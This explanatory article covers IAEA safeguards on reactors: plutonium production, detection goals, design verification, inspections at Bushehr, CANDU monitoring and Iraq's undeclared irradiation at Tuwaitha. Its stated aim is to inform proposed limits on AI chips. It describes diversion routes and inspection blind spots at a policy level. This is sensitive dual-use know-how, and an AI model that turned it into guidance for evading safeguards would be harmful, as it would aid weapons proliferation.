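# How inspectors verify reactor designs and design changes under nuclear safeguards, and what this implies for limits on AI hardware

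## How reactors make plutonium and what safeguards agreements let inspectors check

Nuclear safeguards are the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, uses to verify that states do not use nuclear material and facilities for weapons. Its inspectors examine the designs of reactors and other plants, count the nuclear material in them, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Most countries accept these checks on all their nuclear material because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to do so.

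Reactors are hard to safeguard because the process that produces electricity or medical isotopes also produces plutonium, whatever the owner intends. No design that runs on ordinary uranium fuel avoids this entirely, but engineers can choose one that yields less plutonium, or plutonium less suited to weapons, and inspectors can then check that the operator keeps to it. Proposals to limit AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models, raise a similar problem because the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work. Supporters of such limits often cite nuclear safeguards as a precedent. Whether that precedent applies to chips depends a good deal on the physics of reactors and on inspectors' exact rights.

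### From uranium to plutonium

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. A slow neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus usually splits it. This splitting, called fission, releases heat and two or three new neutrons. On average, one of the new neutrons has to split another nucleus, or the chain reaction dies out. The rest escape the reactor, get absorbed by its structure, or strike uranium-238.

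Uranium-238 hardly ever splits when a slow neutron hits it, and instead captures the neutron. The nucleus then emits two beta particles (electrons) and becomes plutonium-239, according to the 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*. Plutonium-239 splits about as readily as uranium-235, so some of it splits in the reactor and adds to the heat, while the rest builds up in the fuel.

The mix of plutonium isotopes changes the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. When plutonium-239 absorbs a slow neutron, it usually splits, but roughly a quarter of the time it becomes plutonium-240 instead, and further captures produce heavier isotopes. Engineers express the fuel's exposure as burn-up, the heat released per tonne of uranium, usually in megawatt-days per tonne. At low burn-up, a tonne of fuel contains little plutonium, nearly all of it plutonium-239. As burn-up rises, both the amount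 of plutonium and the share that is plutonium-240 increase.

Weapon designers want as little plutonium-240 as possible, because it splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons that complicate their work. By convention, weapon-grade plutonium contains less than about 7 percent plutonium-240. Plutonium in fuel that has spent several years in an ordinary power reactor contains closer to 25 percent. Plutonium above the 7 percent line is still dangerous, and the IAEA classes plutonium of every grade as "direct use" material, meaning that a bomb-maker would not need to enrich or irradiate it further. The only exception is plutonium containing 80 percent or more of the isotope plutonium-238, a far higher share than ordinary power reactors produce.

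### What decides the amount and the grade

The amount of plutonium a reactor makes depends mostly on its thermal power, or heat output. Each fission gives off about the same heat, so the heat output determines how many fissions take place and how many neutrons are available for capture. Thermal power is sometimes confused with electrical power. People commonly call North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon a 5-megawatt (MW) reactor after its electrical rating, but its heat output is about 25 MW.

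Enriching the fuel reduces the plutonium a reactor makes per megawatt-day of heat. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, typically to between 3 and 5 percent for power reactors, so more of the neutrons cause fission and fewer are absorbed by uranium-238.

The moderator slows neutrons so that they cause fission more easily. Ordinary water does this well, but it absorbs so many neutrons that a reactor moderated by it cannot run on natural uranium. Graphite and heavy water (water containing deuterium, a heavier isotope, in place of ordinary hydrogen) absorb far fewer. A country that has either one can run a reactor on natural uranium without an enrichment plant, and more of the spare neutrons go into uranium-238. This is why proliferation cases so often involve graphite and heavy-water reactors.

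The grade of the plutonium depends mostly on how long the fuel stays in the core. An operator who takes the fuel out early gets purer plutonium, but has to load and unload much more uranium for every kilogram. Inspectors can notice this, because it is unusual for a power plant to change its fuel far more often than it needs to for producing cheap electricity.

As a rule of thumb, a reactor with natural-uranium fuel makes about 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. Fission of about 1 gram of uranium releases one megawatt-day. In natural-uranium fuel, each fission leads, very roughly, to one neutron capture in uranium-238, which produces a plutonium atom of almost the same mass as a uranium atom. So about 1 gram of plutonium forms for each gram of uranium that fissions. The true figure is somewhat lower, and falls as burn-up rises, because some of the plutonium is itself consumed.

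The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium as its benchmark for one weapon. At 1 gram per megawatt-day, a reactor makes that much in 8,000 megawatt-days. Dividing 8,000 by the reactor's thermal power in megawatts gives the number of days it needs.

| Thermal power | Plutonium per day at full power | Time to 8 kg at full power | Time to 8 kg if the reactor runs 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 5 g | 1,600 days (about 4.4 years) | 2,000 days (about 5.5 years) |
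| 25 MW | 25 g | 320 days (about 10.5 months) | 400 days (about 13 months) |
| 40 MW | 40 g | 200 days (about 6.5 months) | 250 days (about 8 months) |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates and apply only to natural-uranium fuel. The Tehran Research Reactor has a power of 5 MW, but it runs on fuel with 20 percent uranium-235, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran to the agency's Board of Governors. Its fuel would therefore need much longer than 4.4 years to accumulate 8 kg of plutonium. A large power reactor also uses enriched fuel, but it makes on the order of 200 kg a year because its thermal power is around 3,000 MW. Small research reactors worry inspectors for reasons other than quantity, such as the grade of the plutonium and the ease of putting extra material near the core.

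A state cannot use this plutonium in a weapon until it has separated it from the uranium and the intensely radioactive fission products in the fuel. This step, called reprocessing, requires a shielded plant and experienced people. A reactor without access to reprocessing is therefore only part of a weapons programme. The IAEA accounts for this step when it estimates conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It assumes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic because they assume that all the plants exist, that the state has tested its processes, and that every other component of the weapon is ready.

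### Three routes

A state under safeguards that wants plutonium for weapons can get it in three ways, and the IAEA has a detection objective for each.

A state can divert declared fuel by removing it from peaceful use after it has been recorded and inspectors have counted it. Inspectors have a fair chance of detecting this if they check the fuel against the records item by item and confirm that each item is genuine.

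Undeclared irradiation is a subtler method, in which the operator places unreported uranium in or near the core of a declared reactor, lets it capture neutrons, and then removes it. Every declared fuel element stays where it belongs, so the accounts still balance. The IAEA gives this as its example of the misuse of a facility. To detect it, inspectors need to know where the reactor has room for extra material, which openings that material could pass through, and whether the reactor's operating history fits its declared purpose.

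The last possibility is a reactor that the state never declares. Inspectors have no seals or cameras there, so they depend on other evidence, such as satellite images, trade records, environmental samples, or intelligence that other governments choose to share.

A real programme could combine these. The IAEA calls a sequence of steps towards one weapon's worth of material an acquisition path. In its example, a state diverts declared spent fuel, reprocesses it at a declared plant without reporting it, and then makes metal at a secret location. A check at any of the three places could stop the sequence, so safeguards could still work even if one check is weak.

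The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, concluded that finding undeclared facilities probably mattered more than slightly improving inspections at known ones. After the Gulf War of 1991, investigators had discovered a large covert weapons programme in Iraq, parts of it close to sites that the IAEA was inspecting. The study added that if checks at known plants became lax, diverting material from them would become attractive again. Safeguarding declared reactors is worthwhile partly because it pushes a would-be violator towards building a secret one, which is slower and more expensive.

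### The agreements behind the inspections

Inspectors have only the rights that a state has granted them by treaty. The most important such treaty is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which each NPT member without nuclear weapons must conclude with the IAEA. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the IAEA has both the right and the duty to apply them. The agreements follow a model text that the IAEA's board approved in 1971. However, the normal procedures don't cover ore that is still being mined or processed, and a state may, by special arrangement, withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion.

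Other countries have narrower agreements. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, notes that safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan cover only specific items, and that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) offer selected facilities voluntarily. Inspectors cannot draw conclusions about any of these eight countries as a whole. Countries with very little nuclear material can also suspend most of the detailed procedures through a small quantities protocol. The IAEA's board acknowledged in 2005 that the original protocol was a weakness, and countries that have or plan a reactor cannot have the revised version.

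For two decades the agency concentrated on material that states had declared. In February 1992, according to the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016), the agency's board affirmed that it must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. The agency's practical tools lagged behind this authority, because inspectors who routinely visited only declared plants could learn little about the rest of the country.

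To remedy this, the board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it must describe every building on its nuclear sites, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when it involves no nuclear material, its uranium mines, and its manufacture and trade of certain specialised equipment. Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to places beyond those they visit routinely. Much of this would help expose a secret reactor, because the state would have to find people, parts and fuel for it.

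The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA draws its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only if the country has both agreements in force and the evaluation finds no warning signs. Iran applied the protocol provisionally and stopped in February 2021. In its June 2026 report, the IAEA wrote that it could not give credible assurance about undeclared material and activities in Iran until Iran implemented the protocol.

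### Accounts, seals and the goals for detection

The basic method at declared plants is material accountancy. The operator records all nuclear material that enters, leaves or remains, the state reports these records to the IAEA, and inspectors compare the reports with the records and with their own measurements. At most reactors this is largely a matter of counting, because the fuel comes in solid, identifiable pieces. Accountancy is much harder at a reprocessing plant, where plutonium passes through pipes and tanks in bulk and each measurement has an error. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in 1995 that the accountancy methods then in use could not reliably reveal the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant handling much over 100 tonnes of spent fuel annually. Methods have since been developed further, but a small measurement error on a very large flow can still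 hide a significant loss, a problem that reactors mostly avoid.

Inspectors supplement the accounts with containment and surveillance, using seals, cameras and sensors to detect whether anyone has moved or used material between visits. This helps them maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material and equipment have been, so they do not have to measure everything again at each visit. A gap in the record may be impossible to repair, because a new measurement shows what is there now but not what happened during the gap.

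The model agreement refers to the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities", so the agency had to set numbers for how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect and how soon.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. These planning figures allow for losses in processing and manufacture, so they are not the smallest amounts that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that a state could evade any such threshold by taking a little less in each period and waiting longer. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, and plans against both it and abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant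 quantity all at once.

In the previous edition of its glossary, the IAEA (2002) stated how quickly it aimed to detect an abrupt diversion in a country where it had not yet established the absence of undeclared activities. The goal was to detect it within one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for material such as natural or low-enriched uranium. The agency derived these goals from the conversion times. It has since moved towards a separate plan for each state, with targets such as a certain probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period.

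Inspectors have three months to detect a diversion of spent fuel, and turning the plutonium into weapon parts takes an estimated one to three months, so a very well-prepared state might finish before they detect it. Inspectors have more time when the reactor has yet to make the plutonium. A 40 MW reactor on natural uranium produces about 3.6 kg in three months at full power, less than half the significant quantity of 8 kg, so a state would have to continue its violation through more than one inspection to make that much. The most worrying case is a store of spent fuel that has built up over many years and already contains several times that amount.

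The IAEA does not expect to catch everything. For accountancy, it designed its sampling plans around detection probabilities of 90 percent where it wanted a high level and 20 percent where a low level was enough, while keeping the false alarm rate at 5 percent or less. Even a 20 percent chance of exposure may deter a government that has a great deal to lose.

### Design information and when it is due

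Inspectors need design information because counting fuel will not reveal undeclared irradiation or show whether a reactor has the power its owner claims. The state provides this information by describing the facility on a form called the Design Information Questionnaire. The description covers the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the form and flow of nuclear material through it, and the procedures for keeping accounts. IAEA staff use it to decide where to measure and where to put seals and cameras. They also list the essential equipment, meaning the items that determine what the plant can do and whether it can run.

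IAEA staff first check that the design documents are complete. They then carry out design information verification, walking through the site to confirm that the operator has built, modified and used the facility as the documents state. They have the right to do this throughout the facility's life, from before construction until final decommissioning, even when there is no nuclear material on the site. For a reactor under construction, this is inspectors' main form of access, because there is no nuclear material to count yet.

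The same rules cover design changes. A state must report a significant modification as soon as it decides to make it, then describe the finished work. Inspectors can therefore verify a conversion, which is a change to a reactor's fuel, power or core that reduces its output of weapons material or makes that material less suitable for weapons. They do this by comparing the hardware with the declared design. They can also look for changes with the opposite effect, such as extra cooling that would allow the reactor to run at higher power.

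Code 3.1, in a technical annex to the safeguards agreement, sets the deadline for giving the IAEA design information about a new facility. In the original version, a state normally had to provide it at least 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material for the first time. Because reactors take years to build, a state could install the reactor vessel and finish most of the plant before it had to tell the IAEA about it. Inspectors would then have six months to prepare, and it would be too late for them to influence how the plant was built.

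The board closed this gap in 1992 with what is now called modified Code 3.1. The state must notify the agency as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorise its construction, whichever comes first. At that point it need only give a line or two about the reactor's type and size, and it provides further details as the design develops. It must submit a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and another, describing the plant as built, at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

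The modified rule is partly a practical convenience, since it costs less to plan for a camera in a drawing than to add one to a finished wall. Its legal effect is more important. Under the original rule, an unreported, half-built reactor could be lawful, and its owner could plausibly say that the reporting deadline had not yet arrived. Under the modified rule, failing to report it is a violation even if the reactor has never held fuel, and anyone who spots the building site has grounds to demand an explanation. Because the change took effect through exchanges of letters with individual states, governments and the agency have since argued over who is bound by it, most consequentially over Syria and Iran.

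### Detection, and what it cannot do

Safeguards are meant to detect misuse in time for other states to react, but they cannot physically prevent it. A seal, for example, shows that someone has opened a container but cannot stop a government from opening it. The model agreement reflects this limit in its second aim, "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". In its current glossary, the IAEA likewise promises credible assurance but rules out absolute assurance.

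Inspectors may be able to prove a violation beyond doubt, but they can never definitively prove compliance, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out. Better techniques don't change this, although each additional place inspectors search without finding anything makes a violation less likely. The agency also can't force a state to let inspectors in. It can request a special inspection at a place the state has not declared, and if the state refuses, it can take the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where the outcome depends on politics.

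A state may also act openly, accumulating material legally under inspection, then leaving the treaty and using the material for weapons. Inspectors would detect this immediately but could not prevent it. The relevant measure is then breakout time, the time the state would need to obtain material for one weapon after deciding to break its commitments. This depends on the hardware it owns. A state with a stock of separated plutonium already has the material, but one with only a natural-uranium reactor and fresh fuel must first run the reactor, for about 200 days at 40 MW, and then separate the plutonium. Cutting the power to 20 MW doubles the running time to about 400 days, and the delay remains after the inspectors leave, as long as the operator cannot easily undo the change.

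## Bushehr and other power reactors under routine inspection

Iran's only operating nuclear power plant is at Bushehr, on the Persian Gulf coast. Russian engineers completed it on the site of an unfinished German project, and it first supplied electricity to the grid in 2011. Like most of the world's power reactors, it is a light-water reactor, in which ordinary water both cools the core and slows the neutrons. Its heat output is about 3,000 MW.

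Light-water reactors are among the easier nuclear plants to inspect. Their fuel comes in assemblies, which are long bundles of metal rods that a crane moves one at a time. The core at Bushehr holds 163 assemblies. The operator can exchange fuel only after shutting the reactor down and opening the steel vessel around the core, so no fuel should enter or leave the core between refuellings. Inspectors need to establish that the plant has no other way into the vessel, and then that the vessel stayed closed between refuellings.

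### Checking the plant against its design

Verification of a new reactor's design begins with the state's answers to the Design Information Questionnaire. Durst, Metcalf and colleagues (2009) describe the steps in *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification*, which followed a meeting at Idaho National Laboratory whose participants included former IAEA inspectors. IAEA staff compare the answers with engineering drawings, test data, photographs and even magazine articles, and send any questions back through the national nuclear authority. The officer responsible for the plant then writes a verification plan that lists the checks for each phase of the plant's life, from before construction until decommissioning.

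Inspectors visit the site early because they cannot easily see inside a wall once the concrete has set. They may photograph the moulds before builders fill them, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Nuclear Reactors*, a 2014 guide for designers and operators. Later they walk through the building with detailed plans and look for anything the plans omit.

Inspectors usually measure the building with tape measures, laser distance meters and satellite positioning. They compare its size with that of similar plants to get a rough estimate of capacity. They also follow corridors, trenches and basements to see whether any lead to undeclared space. At a reactor, the most important features to check are the openings large enough for fuel and the cooling system, which limits the reactor's power. These checks are the first protection against undeclared irradiation.

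Inspectors also look for the items on the plant's essential equipment list, which at a reactor would typically include the vessel, the main coolant pumps and the refuelling machine. The IAEA treats a reactor as usable from the day its essential equipment arrives until inspectors have confirmed that the operator has removed or disabled that equipment. Inspectors therefore keep visiting a plant after its owner announces that it has closed, and the agency ends safeguards there only when the nuclear material is also gone.

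Any relevant modification sets off a smaller version of the same procedure. Even if the state reports no changes, inspectors typically repeat the design check once a year, when they verify the fuel inventory.

### Tools for finding changes

Repeating the check is tedious when a room contains hundreds of pipes, and an inspector comparing the room with an old photograph can easily overlook a new pipe. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed a laser scanner to help. It sweeps a beam around the room and measures the distance to every surface that reflects the beam, accurate to about a millimetre. Objects block the scanner's view of whatever is behind them, so inspectors scan from several positions, and software combines the results into a three-dimensional model.

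Jung, Lebrun and colleagues explain in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification* that inspectors first compare the model with the operator's engineering drawings, to confirm that the room matches the declaration, and then keep the model as a reference. On a later visit they scan the room again, possibly from a different spot or with a different scanner. The software calculates how far each surface has moved and highlights every displacement larger than a threshold chosen by the inspector, who then investigates those places.

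If a concealed alteration was already there when inspectors made the first scan, comparing later scans with it will not reveal the alteration, so the initial check against the drawings has to be thorough. The laser also cannot pass through solid objects, so the IAEA has ground-penetrating radar, which can find cavities and buried structures up to 15 metres deep in dry sand or concrete, though wet clay can reduce this to less than a metre. Infrared cameras can reveal warm pipes behind a wall, and a portable X-ray device identifies most metal alloys within seconds.

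Most of the experience with the scanner comes from the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, where inspectors started in 1996 with tape measures, sketch pads and Polaroid cameras and began scanning in 2002. Several of its buildings have as many as four basement levels, and at the busiest stage of construction inspectors checked the design every month. Durst and colleagues acknowledge that a power reactor requires much less of this work. Jung and colleagues describe the scanner's use on reactor containments, the thick-walled buildings around the reactor vessel, as still being tested.

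### An operating cycle

Fresh fuel usually reaches a reactor in containers sealed by the IAEA. An inspector removes the seal, watches the operator unload the assemblies, counts them and reads the identification number on each. A hand-held radiation detector can confirm that an assembly contains uranium. The fuel then stays in storage, sometimes monitored by a camera, until the next refuelling.

Most safeguarded reactors run for 12 to 18 months between refuellings. When the operator opens the vessel, inspectors may install a temporary extra camera in case the permanent one fails. Before the vessel closes again, they count the assemblies in the core and, if possible, read their identification numbers through the water. They then seal the vessel, usually at the concrete slab or missile shield above it, so that nobody can reach the fuel without breaking the seal wire. They may combine a copper-brass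 seal with an electronic one.

Used fuel goes through a transfer channel into a deep pool, where the water cools it and shields people from its radiation. The agency keeps cameras over the pool and may put a seal on the channel's gate. The cameras sit in tamper-indicating enclosures with battery backup, and some send images or status reports off-site. Inspectors review the recordings on their next visit to see whether anyone has moved fuel or brought in an unexpected transport cask.

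To check that the objects in the pool are spent fuel, inspectors stand on a bridge above the water and look straight down through a Cherenkov viewing device. Radiation from spent fuel produces electrons that travel through the water faster than light does in water, which creates a faint glow called Cherenkov light that a metal dummy does not produce. For fuel that has cooled for many years or had a low burn-up, the operator may have to raise an assembly so that inspectors can measure its radiation with another instrument.

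Once a year, normally during a shutdown, inspectors compare everything on site with the accounts. They sometimes visit several sites simultaneously, so that a state can't fill a gap at one plant with fuel borrowed from another. The IAEA's guide matches each kind of violation with the measures that could reveal it:

| What a state might do | What could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Take fresh fuel from the store | Counting, identification numbers, seals, radiation measurements, simultaneous inspections |
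| Take fuel from the core | Counting, identification numbers, seals on the closed core, cameras |
| Irradiate undeclared material in or near the core | Design information verification, seals, cameras, radiation measurements, power monitors |
| Take spent fuel from the pool | Counting, identification numbers, cameras, seals, Cherenkov and other radiation measurements |
| Take fuel from a shipment | Checks before the operator closes the cask, a seal on the cask, checks at the destination |

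Some of these measurements are fairly coarse. At a reactor, inspectors mostly test for gross defects, the agency's term for items missing all or most of their declared material. This can expose a dummy assembly but may not reveal the loss of a few rods. Plants with equipment for replacing individual rods therefore raise more concern, because an assembly there is no longer an indivisible item.

The exact composition of used fuel is also hard to calculate and, according to the guide, even harder to measure accurately. Inspectors of a light-water reactor can tolerate this uncertainty because they count whole fuel assemblies, which are large. A spent assembly from a reactor like Bushehr contains roughly 4 kg of plutonium, so a state would have to remove about two to obtain a significant quantity. Their removal should leave either two empty spaces in the storage racks or two dummy assemblies that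 do not glow as spent fuel does.

### Why early unloading would be visible

A particular concern at Bushehr is that Iran could unload fuel early. Ali Ahmad and colleagues estimated in 2014 that an annual fuel load removed after a few months could contain about 50 kg of weapon-grade plutonium. That amount is about six significant quantities. They gave this possibility as the reason the IAEA inspects the plant quarterly. The quarterly interval also matches the agency's three-month detection goal for irradiated fuel.

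An early unloading would be difficult to conceal. The operator would have to shut the reactor down, break the seals above the vessel, and move dozens of intensely radioactive assemblies to the pool in view of the cameras. Outside the plant, Iran's grid would lose roughly 1,000 MW, and the flow of warm water into the Gulf, which satellites can detect, would largely stop. Iran would also need replacement fuel, which it buys from Russia, to restart the reactor on schedule.

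A shutdown alone proves little, since every power station sometimes stops for repairs. Inspectors would look for broken seals and for irradiated fuel that had reached the pool months early. If the cameras transmitted no images, inspectors might not find this evidence until their next quarterly visit. By then, a state with a reprocessing plant ready could have begun to separate the plutonium, though it would first have had to move the fuel out of the pool and past the cameras.

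### Inspections at Bushehr in 2025 and 2026

Inspections at Bushehr continued after Israel and the United States attacked other Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. The IAEA (2025) reported two inspections there on 27 and 28 August. A second round of attacks began on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all verification in Iran. Iran reported attacks on the Bushehr site in March and April, and the IAEA saw in satellite images that a structure about 350 metres from the reactor had been damaged.

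Inspectors returned on 1–3 June 2026, more than three months after the agency suspended its work in Iran. Seals and cameras are meant to cover such a gap, provided that they keep working. The visit included an inspection and a design information verification, which the agency described as part of its regular quarterly work at the plant. Inspectors also examined updated questionnaires for the operating reactor and two more units planned for the site.

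Inspectors visited again in September. The fullest account is Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a partly condensed Persian version of the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November. It describes routine inspection and verification in September and October, including a check of the physical inventory and the units' design information. The Persian text is not an official release, but Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) also mentions the September visit. According to Fakti.bg's *Iran Reports IAEA Inspection at Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant*, Iran's foreign ministry announced another inspection in early November, which the IAEA had not publicly confirmed.

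In October inspectors also began preparing to verify spent fuel at Bushehr before it moves to a new dry store, a transfer that Tabnak's text dates to 2027. The timing matters because inspectors can see fuel through the clear water of a pool but not inside a closed cask. Before such transfers, they normally identify and measure each assembly, then apply two independent forms of containment and surveillance to the cask, chosen so that no single fault or act of tampering can defeat both.

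All this applies only to Bushehr. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the facilities bombed in June 2025 (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency can check Bushehr's fuel against the plant's accounts, but it cannot learn from those checks what is happening at the other sites.

### Reactors that refuel while running

Sealing the core would not work at a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design that uses natural uranium and heavy water, because operators refuel it while it runs. The fuel comes in bundles about half a metre long, which sit in several hundred horizontal tubes. Machines at the two ends of a tube push fresh bundles in and collect used ones. A typical unit discharges a dozen or more bundles a day on average.

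This flexibility worries safeguards planners because the operator could remove fuel early, at low burn-up, without losing any electricity or needing a shutdown that an outside observer would see.

Inspectors therefore monitor fuel movements continuously. Core discharge monitors, which are radiation detectors inside the containment, register irradiated fuel as it leaves the core. Bundle counters then record each bundle on its way to the pool. Inspectors compare the two sets of data with each other, with the operator's records and with the number of bundles in the pool. An operator who unloaded the whole core at half the normal burn-up would have to discharge twice as many bundles for the same amount of heat, and the counters would record the increase.

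The small size of the bundles helps somewhat, because each used bundle contains only about 70 grams of plutonium and a state would need more than a hundred to reach 8 kg. But there are thousands of bundles, and the monitoring must be continuous. If a camera above a light-water reactor fails, an intact seal still shows that the core stayed closed. At a CANDU, fuel may have come out during the hours or days when a detector was down, and inspectors have to reconstruct what happened from the other instruments.

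### Cores that stay closed for years

Some designers of small modular reactors propose instead a core that is sealed at the start and not refuelled for many years. According to the IAEA's guide, this would make both misuse and the diversion of spent fuel much more difficult. Inspectors would also have fewer critical moments to attend, because the operator would rarely open the vessel.

The drawback is that inspectors couldn't count the fuel. Annual verification at an ordinary reactor relies on the core being open from time to time, but this type of core stays closed for a decade. Inspectors would have to rely on the original count and an unbroken record of seals and surveillance since then. If the seals or surveillance failed in the sixth year, they might have to choose between accepting the gap in the record and asking the owner to open a reactor that was never designed for routine opening.

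A core that has to last for years also starts with more fissile material than it needs, and contains neutron absorbers that restrain the chain reaction until they burn away. According to the IAEA, undeclared material in such a core might have little effect on the operating data that inspectors can monitor. The agency suggests requiring a design that prevents anyone from inserting or removing such material, verifying this before the reactor starts, and relying on robust seals afterwards. The design check before start-up would then have to provide much of the assurance that inspectors get from repeated fuel counts at Bushehr.

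Other features of small reactors could also make inspection harder. Liquid sodium and lead-bismuth coolants are opaque, so inspectors could not see the fuel through them. Small plants in remote places give off little heat for a satellite to detect. A site with many units might need many more inspections. Shorter fuel elements are easier to conceal, although a state would have to take more of them.

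### Weaknesses of design verification

The workshop that Durst and colleagues reported on in 2009 found that design verification depended heavily on individual inspectors' knowledge and experience. Inspectors needed to understand several kinds of engineering drawings, from piping diagrams to structural plans, but many had no training in reading them. The IAEA owned three of the laser scanners, all of an older model, and one stayed permanently at Rokkasho. About 40 inspectors had learned to use the scanner, but as many as 10 of them had since left. The agency was then applying safeguards at 949 facilities and other locations, including 197 power plants.

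Confidentiality slows the work further. A good scan of a plant records its owner's commercial secrets as well as the features inspectors care about. At Rokkasho, drawings stayed in locked cabinets under joint seal, and the Japanese authorities and the operator made sure inspectors did not take scan data back to Vienna. Inspectors had to do all the analysis in an on-site office, and combining several scans of a crowded room took a long time.

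Many of the proposed remedies were cheap. The team estimated $100,000 for a year of training in technical drawings, $600,000 for three more scanners, and $50,000 to demonstrate software that compares old photographs with new ones. It also wanted new model answers to the questionnaire, since the existing ones were thirty years old. All the costed proposals for the first year came to about $1.1 million, a small sum next to the price of a reactor. To help settle the disputes over data, which money alone would not do, the team suggested secured portable computers that would let inspectors consult drawings and earlier reports as they walked through the plant. A person would still have to judge whether a moved pipe detected by software was the result of maintenance or had a more serious explanation.

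A more ambitious remedy is safeguards by design, which means planning for inspection while the plant is being designed. Designers can reduce the number of openings through which fuel could leave, provide mountings and reliable power for cameras, and arrange the pool so that inspectors can see every assembly from above. They can also choose lamps that don't drown out the Cherenkov glow. The IAEA estimates that early planning can keep the cost of safeguards as low as 0.1 percent of a power plant's capital cost, or $5 million on a $5 billion plant. Drilling a cable route through a finished containment wall costs far more and may raise questions about the plant's safety licence.

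The approach is voluntary, and designers who have never dealt with inspectors may see little reason to adopt it. The agency argues that a plant that is easy to inspect should appeal to customers in countries where safeguards are compulsory, and should lose less operating time to inspections. The approach is most useful for new types of reactor. According to the guide, a new analysis of diversion routes is unlikely to be worthwhile for established designs, because they already have a working safeguards approach.

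## Undeclared irradiation in inspected research reactors in Iraq, Libya and elsewhere

At Bushehr, inspectors can seal the reactor and count large pieces of fuel that rarely move. They can seldom do this at research reactors, which supply neutrons for experiments, materials testing and medical isotope production, so staff routinely put samples in and take them out. More than 50 countries operate research reactors, according to the 2019 IAEA Bulletin article *Verifying the Research*, and the IAEA applies safeguards at about 150 facilities that have them.

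At a workshop in Grenoble in December 2013, the United States, France and the United Kingdom agreed to study how to strengthen these safeguards. They were worried by a series of cases of misuse of research reactors that had gone unnoticed for years. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (2016), by Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon of US national laboratories, reports the results.

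### Why research reactors are harder to verify

In the most common type of research reactor, the core sits in an open pool of water. Inspectors can usually see the fuel from above, but staff can also easily reach the core and place objects beside it. Some more powerful reactors enclose the core in a tank, which hides the fuel but leaves fewer openings to watch. Heavy-water reactors have large cores with room for many experiments, and operators can refuel some of them while they run. Many research reactors are one of a kind, so inspectors can't simply reuse one reactor's safeguards plan at another.

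A research reactor has channels among its fuel elements, more positions around the core, and tubes that carry neutron beams out through the shielding. Staff use many of these every day, so the IAEA cannot keep them under seal.

Only some of these positions would be useful for making plutonium in quantity. The uranium an operator inserts, known as a target, needs space and cooling. It also absorbs neutrons, so the core must have enough surplus neutrons to keep the chain reaction going. Cores with enriched fuel often do. Natural-uranium cores have very few to spare, and Reid and colleagues consider diversion of their spent fuel a greater concern than hidden targets.

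A research reactor's operating records are also less informative than a power station's. The reactor may run for a few hours, stop for a week and then run at a different power, all for legitimate reasons. Many research reactors have large safety margins and could run above their official power if the cooling system allowed it.

Hot cells are a further difficulty. These are heavily shielded rooms where staff handle radioactive material with mechanical arms. Medical isotope producers need them, but a state can also use them to separate small amounts of plutonium. Some states have left hot cells out of the design information they gave the IAEA, arguing that no nuclear material would be processed there.

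### Tuwaitha

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and placed its declared reactors under safeguards. Its main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha near Baghdad, had a Soviet-supplied pool reactor, the IRT-5000. The reactor's power rose from 2 to 5 MW in 1978 (IAEA Bulletin, 1994). Inspectors visited the site twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the areas they inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site.

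In 1979 Iraq set up a radiochemical laboratory at Tuwaitha with equipment from an Italian company. According to Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, the staff practised on unirradiated fuel from 1983 to 1987. In 1988 they processed a spent fuel element from the IRT-5000 reactor and extracted 2.26 grams of plutonium. This element was exempt from safeguards, as agreements permit for small quantities of material. They later separated another 2.7 grams from natural-uranium fuel that Iraq had made itself. Iraq had irradiated this fuel in the reactor without reporting it, which violated its safeguards agreement.

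The total was about 5 grams, roughly 1/1,600 of a significant quantity, though Thorne gives it as six grams. The home-made fuel had never been in the accounts, so inspectors could not detect it by counting.

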